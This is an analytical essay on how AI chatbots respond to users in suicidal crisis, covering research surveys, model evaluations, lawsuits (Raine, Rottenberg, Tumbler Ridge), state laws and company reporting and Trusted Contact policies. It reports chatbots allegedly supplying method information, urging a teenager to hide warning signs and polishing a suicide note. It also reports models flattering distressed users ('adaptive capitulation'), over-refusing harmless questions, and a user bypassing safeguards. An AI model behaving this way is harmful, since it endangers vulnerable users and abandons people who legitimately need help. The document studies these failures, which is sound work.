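Kaveladze and colleagues don't show that companies choose this design mainly to avoid liability. Companies might also refuse because they fear giving bad advice, and Kaveladze and colleagues accept that refusals protect users from unreliable guidance. But companies do face legal risk. When a family sued the chatbot company Character.AI over a death, the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit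 With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A lawyer can quote much more from hours of conversation with a suicidal user than from a helpline message.

Kaveladze and colleagues propose modelling chatbots on "community helpers", or gatekeepers, such as teachers, religious leaders and peers who have learned to recognise a crisis, calm the person down and connect them with further help. An early account, from 1971, described this approach as "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure".

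A chatbot following this model would ask the chef how much danger he is in and keep talking to him before and during any referral. Together they would look for help he might really use, such as his brother, a local support group or an online counsellor. If he was nervous about ringing a crisis line, he could practise the call first. The chatbot would tell him that trained people are more reliable than it is, and recommend emergency care if he needed it, even if he objected.

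The comparison with a teacher has limits. A teacher can see a pupil's face, walk with him to the school counsellor and ask after him the next day. A teacher who handles such conversations badly affects a few pupils, whereas the same flaw in a chatbot affects everyone who uses it. Unlike a teacher, a chatbot company may also earn more when a distressed person keeps talking.

Kaveladze and colleagues also admit that a chatbot's character can make it harder to respond to a crisis. If it has spent months playing a teenager's zany alien friend, suddenly becoming a serious helper may be jarring, but so would handling a crisis as an alien. They limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents and want stricter safeguards for younger children.

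The 14 authors declare several interests. Half of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, and Microsoft Research supported the work. Two others work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. Jessica Schleider co-founded the company Navi and is its chief scientific adviser, and she has served unpaid on an advisory board for Koko.

These interests matter most for the proposal that governments give a "safe harbour" from liability to developers who can show that their product follows agreed guidelines for crisis support. Microsoft would benefit from such a rule and is a defendant, alongside OpenAI, in the lawsuits described in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). This is a reason to look for evidence from people without a stake in the proposal, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

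### People who turned to a chatbot

The best evidence for this approach comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 American adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. The evidence isn't independent, because all ten researchers also helped to write the argument against automatic referral.

The research team found the respondents through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit organisation, in May and June 2025. Each respondent wrote about one memorable occasion, including what led to it, why they chose a chatbot, what they asked and what they did next. Three researchers then sorted the answers into themes. The team also interviewed 16 mental health clinicians and advocates.

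About a third of the respondents turned to the chatbot because they feared other people's judgement, and about a third because they couldn't reach a professional or a friend. A quarter didn't want to burden anyone. The most common use was to let their feelings out, and four in five were satisfied with the conversation.

Afterwards, 60% took what the researchers call an evidence-based positive action:

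- 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested;
- 20% sought professional care;
- 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer.

One person calmed down enough to phone their regular therapist in the morning, and called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge". Another 16% of the respondents went to sleep, which may also have helped if it got them through a dangerous night.

None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. More than half had never tried one, and some people fear what will happen if they call. One respondent grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to bed.

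Ajmani and colleagues conclude that many people in crisis aren't yet ready to act on a referral. They recommend "bridge conversations" in which the chatbot helps the person choose somebody to contact and work out what to say. The chef might decide to text his brother, "Bad night. Can you ring me tomorrow?" That is a much smaller step than calling a stranger, and he doesn't have to explain everything.

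The survey is too weak to show that chatbots cause such steps. It had no comparison group, so some of the people who talked to a friend might have done so anyway. Only four of the respondents described being actively suicidal. People who had a terrible experience may not have volunteered, and anyone who died could not have. The researchers didn't collect the conversations, so they relied on what people remembered.

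The 60% figure also includes people who only used a coping technique. Only 38% sought professional care or talked to a peer. Breathing exercises can help, but the researchers treat them as preparation for getting support from another person.

### The dangers of a longer conversation

Helpline messages at least don't encourage people to depend on them. One of the survey's respondents regularly used the Character.AI chatbot to find the motivation to get out of bed, and was too embarrassed to tell anyone. Ajmani and colleagues want chatbots to notice when someone keeps returning in a crisis or avoids other people, and to encourage human contact. But a person with no friends, no therapist and no money may return every night because nothing better is available, and a chatbot that withdraws would make that person's life worse.

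Better support also requires more personal information. To help the chef contact his brother, the chatbot has to learn that he has one and perhaps that they quarrelled last year. Ajmani and colleagues want companies to collect as little as possible, let users delete it, and never train models on crisis conversations. The chatbot can remember that the chef trusts his brother without keeping the details of the quarrel.

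Unreliable advice is a more immediate danger. Ajmani and colleagues describe a test in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked for information that hinted at a suicide plan. OpenAI's GPT-4o provided the information. A trained helper would probably have noticed the connection and asked about it.

Sympathetic replies can also do harm. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may repeatedly ask whether something terrible will happen, and each reassurance can strengthen the compulsion to ask. The leader of a support group told the researchers that it might be more helpful for ChatGPT to say "it's OK to not know". That is good advice for this condition but would be dangerous for someone asking whether chest pain is serious, so the chatbot has to distinguish between the two kinds of question.

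Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI has admitted about ChatGPT. This is a serious problem for the community helper model, in which the chatbot is supposed to keep talking.

### How models perform in tests

A chatbot can fail by missing a danger or by treating a harmless question as dangerous. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) looked for both failures in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Clinicians first rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions about suicide. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini each question 100 times.

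ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered the questions that clinicians rated as highest risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions, but Gemini often declined even to give basic statistics. For questions in between, how often the chatbots answered didn't reliably follow the clinicians' ratings. A simple rule can handle the obvious cases, but many people in distress ask questions of intermediate risk.

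The length of the conversation makes a large difference. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) gives results for several versions of Claude.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response to one message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Refusal of a harmless message | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Appropriate response in a longer simulated conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
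| Appropriate response when continuing a real conversation begun by an older model | 36% | 73% | 70% |

All three models look nearly perfect on single messages, but much less so in longer conversations. The last test is especially hard because the new model has to change direction after earlier replies that may have been poor. The newer models improved most on the longer tests, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

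The refusal rates probably understate needless alarm, because they don't count replies that help a student with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* but add a helpline number. Anthropic also set the standard by which it judged its own models, and Keeman and Keeman's comparison of graders shows how much that choice can matter.

OpenAI also reported progress in October 2025, estimating that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It put reliability in long conversations at over 95%. The two companies used different tests, so these figures don't show whose chatbot is safer, and both have since released newer models.

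A chatbot must also decide how much to help a distressed person who asks for something other than a suicide method. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 with a user who says they felt like they were dying that day and that people treat them as past their prime at 30. Depending on the version, the user then asks which luxury item would impress people, where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and surgery. Lee ran each version 100 times on each model, for a total of 900 sessions.

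All three models usually told the user that the thing they wanted wouldn't cure their distress. Claude never helped them get it, while GPT helped in 91% of sessions and Grok in 99%, mostly while giving this warning. Lee uses "adaptive capitulation" for responses in which the model agrees that the world is unfair to the user and then uses this to justify helping. Users may take the shopping advice and ignore the rest.

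Lee thinks Claude's approach has a drawback too, because it assumes that the user's goal is entirely illegitimate. Lee's objection seems right for the handbag. An adult who has had a terrible day may still buy one, and withholding advice about handbags prevents little harm. Appetite suppressants and surgery are more serious, so the case for asking the user to wait and to see a doctor is stronger. In either case, if a user says they feel like they are dying, the assistant should first ask what they mean.

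Lee proposes that a chatbot give the help and gently suggest once that something else may be behind the distress, but hasn't tested whether this works. The sample is also effectively smaller than 900 sessions, because they repeat three short scripts that all start with the same two messages. Lee also used the models without the instructions that companies normally add to their consumer apps.

### Sophie Rottenberg

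Sophie Rottenberg died in February 2025, and her parents found her conversations with ChatGPT several months later. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described them that August in a *New York Times* essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*. The public knows the conversations mainly through Reiley's account, which quotes only parts of them.

According to Reiley, Sophie had instructed ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry. The chatbot suggested things like exercise, sunlight and mindfulness, and repeatedly encouraged her to get professional help. When she wrote that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving, it urged her to reach out to someone immediately. She also wrote that she hadn't told anyone else about her suicidal thoughts, including her therapist, and didn't intend to.

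Sophie told her parents in December that she was suicidal, Reiley writes, but assured them they needn't worry. She later asked ChatGPT to improve the note she was leaving for them. Reiley faults the chatbot for making it easier for her daughter to hide how bad things were, but doesn't say that it killed her.

On this account, ChatGPT didn't avoid the subject, and much of its advice was reasonable. But it may have neglected her by continuing to recommend help after she had said that she wasn't telling her therapist the truth. At that point, it probably had its best opportunity to respond differently. It could have asked what she was afraid would happen if she told her therapist, and offered to help her write two honest sentences to read out at the next appointment.

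Her earlier messages about anxiety called for ordinary support, and her first mention of suicide called for a direct question. Once she had named a time, a proportionate response would have been much more insistent. Harry would have asked whether she was safe that night, helped her make a safety plan, pressed her to contact a particular person, and recommended emergency care if she couldn't stay safe. Harry would also have told her plainly that it was not a therapist and couldn't keep her safe.

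The chatbot should have refused to work on her farewell note, which was a sign of immediate danger, and then asked whether she was about to attempt suicide. Nobody can know whether this would have saved her. Whether the chatbot should also have told someone is a separate question, because that would have overridden her wish for secrecy.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed what Bloomberg Government called the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. Both sides agree that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, but disagree about what the conversations show and whether they caused his death.

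The parents allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people who loved him. Their complaint says that he began by using it for schoolwork, and that it later gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help write a farewell letter. It also says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody stopped the conversations.

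In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had been suicidal for years before he used it, and that he had broken its rules by bypassing its safeguards. It also accused the family of quoting the conversations selectively.

The stages in this table come from the parents' complaint, and no court has established that they happened as described.

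| Stage, as the parents allege it | What a proportionate response might have been |
|---|---|
| He says that life feels meaningless | Ask what he means and whether he is thinking about suicide; encourage him to talk to a parent or another adult he trusts |
| He asks about methods | Withhold the information whatever reason he gives, ask about immediate danger, offer a crisis line and keep talking |
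| He describes a suicide attempt | Tell him to get medical help and an adult at once, and treat everything he says afterwards as more serious |
| He says he wants his family to find out and stop him, and ChatGPT urges him to keep the signs hidden | Support his wish to be found out, and help him tell them immediately |
| He talks about his final plans | Refuse any help with them and urge him to call emergency services or wake his parents |

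Several of these stages, if they happened as alleged, didn't require fine judgement, although the right response is easier to see afterwards than during a conversation about homework and music. A boy who wants his parents to stop him is asking for the human contact that a community helper tries to arrange.

OpenAI's own account is also a problem for the company. If ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help and he remained in danger, repeating the advice was no longer a suitable way to protect him, and it should have tried something else much sooner. The figure may still help OpenAI in court, which supports the claim by Kaveladze and colleagues that a referral can protect a company even when it does little for the user.

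The parents' demands would push companies towards avoidance as well. They asked the court to make ChatGPT end conversations in which a user discusses methods of self-harm, which is easy to understand given what the complaint describes. Ending the conversation would prevent the chatbot from giving dangerous information, but it could leave a 16-year-old boy alone in his room when he is most at risk. Withholding the information while helping him reach his parents would address both dangers, if the company can keep the safeguard working for months.

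On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, puts the number at 12. Four of the lawsuits, though not the Raines', also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

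In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the families' case, MLex reported. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from 1 December 2026, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

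*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state governments are also suing the company. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples of harm include promoting suicide, assisting with it, and failing to discourage it. The last example matters for chatbot design because a company could be accused of failing to discourage suicide if its chatbot says too little, as well as if it says the wrong thing.

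### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Companies that operate these systems must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must refer users who express them to a crisis service, such as the 988 line. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

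Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has barred companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must publish the protocol, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made.

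Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026. Without such laws, a small company could sell an artificial girlfriend or boyfriend that had no response to talk of suicide. Showing a helpline number costs a company almost nothing, and some people will use it.

But the laws encourage companies to refer too often. In California, a company can be sued for missing a referral but faces no penalty for making an unnecessary one. Neither New York nor California makes the duty to refer depend on how serious the danger is. A woman with passing suicidal thoughts and no plan gets the same referral as someone who plans to act tonight, and she may soon learn to ignore it.

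California's reporting rule has a similar effect. A company must count its referrals, but not how many people used the service they were referred to or found the message helpful. It must also describe its measures to "prohibit" chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions. A cautious lawyer could read this as a reason to stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all, even though a chatbot that encourages suicide is the bigger danger.

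Neither law forbids a company from doing more. A chatbot can show the chef the helpline number, ask whether he is in danger, and then help him text his brother. Ajmani and colleagues also want to keep referral as one option among several, but they object to crisis protocols, including those in state laws, that treat a helpline message as the whole response.

Legislators could keep the referral and change what companies have to measure. Independent testers could check how often a chatbot misses a crisis, how often it interrupts a harmless conversation, and whether its safeguards still work after hundreds of messages. The safe harbour Kaveladze and colleagues propose would be easier to defend if it depended on passing such tests rather than on following guidelines the companies helped write. It should also leave families free to sue when a chatbot encourages a suicide, because no guideline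 for crisis support could permit such encouragement.

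## Telling relatives, clinicians or the police

Laws in New York and California require a companion chatbot to refer the chef to a crisis service, but they don't require the company to contact his brother, his doctor or the police. Companies mostly decide for themselves when to pass on what a user has confided, a decision therapists have faced for much longer.

### What therapists may reveal

A therapist must keep what patients say in treatment confidential, because few people would describe their worst thoughts to somebody who might repeat them. But the therapist may disclose it if the patient agrees, and usually must if a court orders disclosure or somebody is abusing a child.

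The best-known exception comes from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was abroad for the summer. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her that October.

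Her parents sued, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court held that the therapists had a duty to warn her. After psychiatrists protested, the court reheard the case, and in 1976 it replaced this with a broader duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It held that a patient's confidentiality gives way when others are in danger. A therapist might meet the duty by warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

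The ruling imposed a narrower duty than people often assume. The court told therapists to disclose discreetly and only when necessary, and it didn't require them to report every threat or predict violence perfectly. The duty also depended on the special relationship between therapist and patient, so it didn't apply to a stranger who overheard a threat. In 1980 the same court found that a county had no duty to warn local families about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood.

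One judge, William Clark, objected to a duty to warn in 1976, arguing that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence would increase because fewer dangerous people got treatment. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in 2014 by comparing American states before and after they adopted such duties, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. That is surprisingly large given that psychiatric patients commit only a small share of homicides, so other differences between the states may explain part of it. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that more reporting always makes people safer.

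### Why danger to oneself is different

Tammy Bellah's parents argued that her psychiatrist should have told them she was suicidal. In 1978 a Californian appeal court held that a psychiatrist must take reasonable care of a suicidal patient, but that the Tarasoff duty does not extend to suicide and so does not require the psychiatrist to tell the family.

American health privacy rules let clinicians disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat to the patient or to anyone else. Britain's General Medical Council advises doctors that if an adult with capacity refuses to let them share information, they should usually respect the refusal, even when this leaves the patient, but nobody else, at risk of death.

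The main reason for the difference is that a potential victim hasn't agreed to the risk. A warning is also more useful to her. Tarasoff could have stayed somewhere else if she had known about the threat, but a suicidal man already knows he is in danger. Telling his sister helps only if she can do something for him that he and his therapist can't.

The distinction between threats to oneself and threats to others is weaker when the suicidal person is a child or is too ill to make the decision. It disappears if a man plans to kill himself by driving into oncoming traffic. It can also seem perverse, because suicide kills more people worldwide than homicide does, so a company that reports only threats to others leaves out the more common danger. That is a good reason to do more for suicidal users, but it doesn't show that calling the police is the right way to help them.

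### What carries over to a company

Some users confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, and Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT things that she kept from her therapist. This supports giving chatbot companies some duty to protect such users. But a therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, while a chatbot company accepts nearly anyone who signs up.

The court in Tarasoff judged therapists by the ordinary standards of their profession, but no comparable standard exists for reading a stranger's chats. A therapist can notice that a patient smells of alcohol, ask about earlier violence and see the patient again. A reviewer at a software company has only the text, which might be a threat, a joke or part of a novel.

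Another of the judges, Stanley Mosk, doubted that even psychiatrists could predict violence, and would have held them liable only if they had actually predicted it. That limit seems fairer to a company than holding it liable for what its reviewers should have foreseen, but it would also give the company a reason not to look closely.

A therapist has more options than a chatbot company, such as changing the treatment or arranging a hospital bed. The company can close the account, tell somebody, or let the chatbot keep talking to the user. Closing the account stops the user from misusing the chatbot but may also end the company's only contact with that person.

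Two clinical practices carry over well to AI monitoring. Clinicians disclose as little as possible, and only to somebody who can help, and they explain the limits of confidentiality before a patient confides anything.

### OpenAI's rules on police and parents

In August 2025 OpenAI said that its reviewers might refer a case to the police if a user posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

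Many users were angry that OpenAI would report anyone, and Al-Sibai collected their objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse. Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would know where a user was, and how it would stop someone from posing as an enemy and typing threats to make police raid the enemy's home. Others expected the reporting to expand under public and government pressure, even if it excluded self-harm for now.

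That last prediction soon looked plausible. In an interview that autumn, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person talked seriously about suicide and the company couldn't reach the parents, according to Fox News. Altman's blog post in September limited such calls to cases of imminent harm.

Treating teenagers differently is easy to defend because they are often less able to judge a decision like this and their parents are responsible for them. But going straight from an unanswered message to the police skips several milder steps. An aunt or a school counsellor might reach a 15-year-old sooner and frighten her less. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering letting teenagers name their own emergency contact, with parental oversight, which would add such a step.

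OpenAI's alerts to parents, which began in September 2025, go out by email, text message, push notification or all three. Parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI promises to tell them only what they need to keep the teenager safe. The alerts may be rare even when they are needed. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports on tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which produced two alerts from 450 prompts. OpenAI disputes the tests. One crisis can take many prompts, so the ratio isn't a detection rate. But a parent who relies on the alerts could easily assume that no alert means the teenager is safe.

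In April 2026, two months after a former ChatGPT user killed eight people in Canada, OpenAI said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This was firmer than its August 2025 statement that it "may" refer imminent threats. OpenAI also said its criteria were flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Flexible criteria can catch a vague but real plan, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell what will lead to a report. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* complained that the company still hadn't explained its system in detail.

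The April rules describe alerts to parents but don't mention calling the police about a suicidal teenager. They also say that OpenAI may, in some sensitive cases, contact "others who are best positioned to help", which could include a relative the user never chose.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

For adults at risk of suicide, OpenAI added Trusted Contact in May 2026. It works like this:

1. The user names one adult in the settings. The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea.
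2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. If the contact declines, the user can name somebody else.
3. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user and suggests ways to speak to the contact first.
4. Trained staff review the case, ideally in under an hour.
5. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with a link to advice but no transcript.

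The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that the feature works only with personal accounts, not business ones.

Alerting a contact the user chose in advance is largely proportionate. The user gets a chance to speak to that person first and gives up little privacy. The alert also respects the user's earlier agreement, which matters more than a guess about what a person in crisis would want.

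Leaving out the transcript makes it harder for the contact to judge the danger, though. Suppose a mother in another city learns at three in the morning that her son mentioned self-harm in a worrying way. She can't tell whether he had a passing thought or has a plan for tonight. OpenAI advises contacts to call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger and, if they get no reply, to consider asking another trusted person to check on them. So a message to one chosen contact can still lead to a visit from a neighbour or the police. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating how urgent the reviewers think the situation is, without quoting the user.

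OpenAI recommends choosing a relative or close friend who is usually reachable. It warns users not to rely on the feature alone and stresses that the feature is not an emergency service.

A therapist knows the patient's history and has her own duty of confidentiality, but she may not see a message sent on Saturday night until Monday. She might also decline to be the contact for fear of being blamed if she misses a message. A patient could instead name a friend and agree with the therapist on what the friend should do.

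### Who knows about it

Trusted Contact can't help users who don't know about it. In September 2026 an NPR reporter found that neither she nor her editor, both ChatGPT users, had received a notice about the feature. A colleague then set up a new account, and the app didn't mention it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app.

OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice conversations. ChatGPT "may" suggest it in typed conversations to users who seem suicidal or very distressed. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

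The mental health specialists NPR consulted had mixed views. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thought OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found it simple to set up, but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups run by her organisation, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts had asked for an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly.

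Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was more doubtful. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may not want to name anybody. Lockman wasn't sure that a chatbot could overcome this reluctance, or match a clinician who helps a patient choose the right person. She still saw the feature as another chance to connect people with human support.

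These views are compatible. The feature probably suits people who already accept help from others and helps least those who have told nobody. OpenAI could reach more people in both groups by offering it when a user creates an account, much as a dentist's form asks for an emergency contact. Users who skip the question would at least know that the option exists.

### Later changes and other companies

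On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced more changes, mostly about violence. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when somebody seems to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Ending a chat may interrupt a dangerous obsession, but it also removes a chance to calm the person down.

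OpenAI also said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. The company didn't break the figure down either, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals were false alarms or whether any concerned self-harm. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

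Police can also ask OpenAI for data. Between July and December 2025 the company received ten emergency requests from governments and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026 it received 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI now appears to contact the police on its own initiative far more often than it receives emergency requests from them.

The main alternatives to ChatGPT have published less specific rules. This table summarises those in place at the end of 2025.

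| Company | What it may tell the authorities | What parents can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Personal data, if disclosure is necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else | Nothing, because Claude is for adults only |
| Google | Information that could prevent death or serious physical harm, including in suicide prevention | When a child with a supervised account first uses its chatbot, Gemini |
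| Meta | Information needed to prevent death or imminent bodily harm | The general topics of a teenager's AI chats, under controls announced in October 2025 |
| Character.AI | Information needed in urgent circumstances to protect users or the public | Time spent and characters used, if the teenager invites the parent, but not what they said |

All four allow the company to tell the authorities about a suicidal user, which OpenAI's August 2025 rule excluded. But they describe only what the company may do, so a user can't predict from them what it will do.

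*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a man who told Claude in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic contacted the San Francisco police four days later. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had neither arrested nor charged him.

In the other case, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home after Anthropic reported the chat, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Brinsa adds that she had written about getting a new gun. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

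Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing who decides whether to make a report, how quickly they decide, or what threshold they use. Brinsa doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet, which seems right because a named target and a gun are strong evidence. A company can't reveal every detail without helping people evade detection, but it could publish the general standard, some invented examples, and how many of its reports turned out to be mistaken.

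### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then shot herself. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after it was flagged for concerning behaviour, but hadn't told the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had considered alerting the police.

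Altman apologised to the town for this failure in April (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits. B.C. premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking out of mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

British Columbia then filed its own suit in California, accusing the company of failing to warn police (Blake, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

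The province's privacy commissioner is separately investigating how ChatGPT used personal information, and whether that use was appropriate given that the chatbot's answers might influence behaviour. In February, the commissioner asked OpenAI for details of its policies and its dealings with the killer. When the company didn't comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI is challenging that order in court. It has also refused to give the provincial government the killer's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

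The refusal makes it hard for outsiders to judge the company's original decision. OpenAI should have told the police if the messages described a plan to attack a school, but the decision was harder if they were vague. The attack came about eight months after the company closed the account, so a rule limited to "imminent" threats might not have covered it. The flexible criteria of April 2026 partly address this problem, because a user no longer has to mention a date to meet them.

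We also can't tell from the deaths alone where the threshold should have been, because a rule that would have caught this user has to be judged by its effects on everyone else it would have caught. Police might have prevented the attack, or they might have visited a teenager, found nothing they could act on and left.

Tumbler Ridge pushes companies towards more reporting mainly because failing to report a dangerous user can harm them far more than reporting a harmless one. A company that doesn't report a user who goes on to kill can face dozens of lawsuits and a government inquiry. Someone whom the police question over a bad joke will rarely have the money or the evidence to sue. In August 2025, Ari Cohn, a lawyer at an American free speech group, had already called OpenAI's reporting a predictable response to lawsuits.

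Some of that pressure is useful when the threat is to other people. The children at the school had no say in what OpenAI did with the account, and they couldn't protect themselves from a danger they didn't know about. A milder step, such as a message to the user's friend, might not have protected them either.

None of this carries over easily to a user who threatens only herself. She already knows about the danger, can say whom she wants told, and may be able to get help from a friend or a doctor without the police. She also loses more if fear of a report keeps her silent, because talking may help her get through the night safely.

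Altman estimated in 2025 that about 1,500 of the roughly 15,000 people worldwide who die by suicide each week might have used ChatGPT, since about a tenth of the world uses it. NPR reports that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm with the chatbot. On these rough figures, more than 650 users discuss suicide or self-harm for each one who dies by suicide. If OpenAI reported even one in a hundred of the users who discuss it, it would send the police about 130,000 cases a quarter, compared with about 200 now.

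Some people threaten both themselves and others. If a man writes that he will kill his wife and then himself, the danger to her is enough to justify telling the police. The company shouldn't keep the case private just because he is also suicidal.

### A contact who turns out to be dangerous

In the summer, a 31-year-old dental nurse chose her boyfriend as her trusted contact. By November he controls her money and has started hitting her. One night she writes to ChatGPT, "I can't do this any more. If he knew I was telling you, he'd go mad."

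OpenAI's warning gives her a chance to remove him before the reviewers finish, but that may not be enough. She has to remember where the setting is while she is in crisis, and if he checks her phone, the warning itself could reveal her distress to him. He would learn from an alert that she has been talking about self-harm, and he could use this to frighten her or to persuade her family that she is unstable.

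The warning should therefore include a button that says "Don't contact this person", and the reviewers should look for signs that the contact is part of the danger. Her second sentence is such a sign, so the reviewers should hold back the message. The chatbot should ask whether she is safe to talk, whether she is thinking about suicide and whether there is someone else she trusts. It could also offer a domestic violence helpline, but it shouldn't send anything that would appear on her locked screen.

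If she has never mentioned the violence, the reviewers have no reason to suspect him, and the button is her only protection. The button can defeat the purpose of naming a contact in advance, because many people in a crisis want to hide it from everyone. But users can already remove a contact whenever they like, and the button only makes this quicker. Users who want a stronger commitment could choose a delay at set-up, provided it doesn't apply when they say that the contact is hurting them.

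He might also have added himself on her phone without asking her. His acceptance of the invitation shows only that he wants the role. OpenAI could ask her every few months, in an ordinary conversation, whether he is still the right person. Allowing a second contact would also help, because she could then remove him and still have someone.

A teenager with a violent father may have linked her account because he insisted, and an alert about self-harm could put her in more danger at home. Reviewers who see signs of abuse should be able to withhold the alert and involve a child protection service instead. This is one of the few cases where telling an authority may be less intrusive than telling the family.

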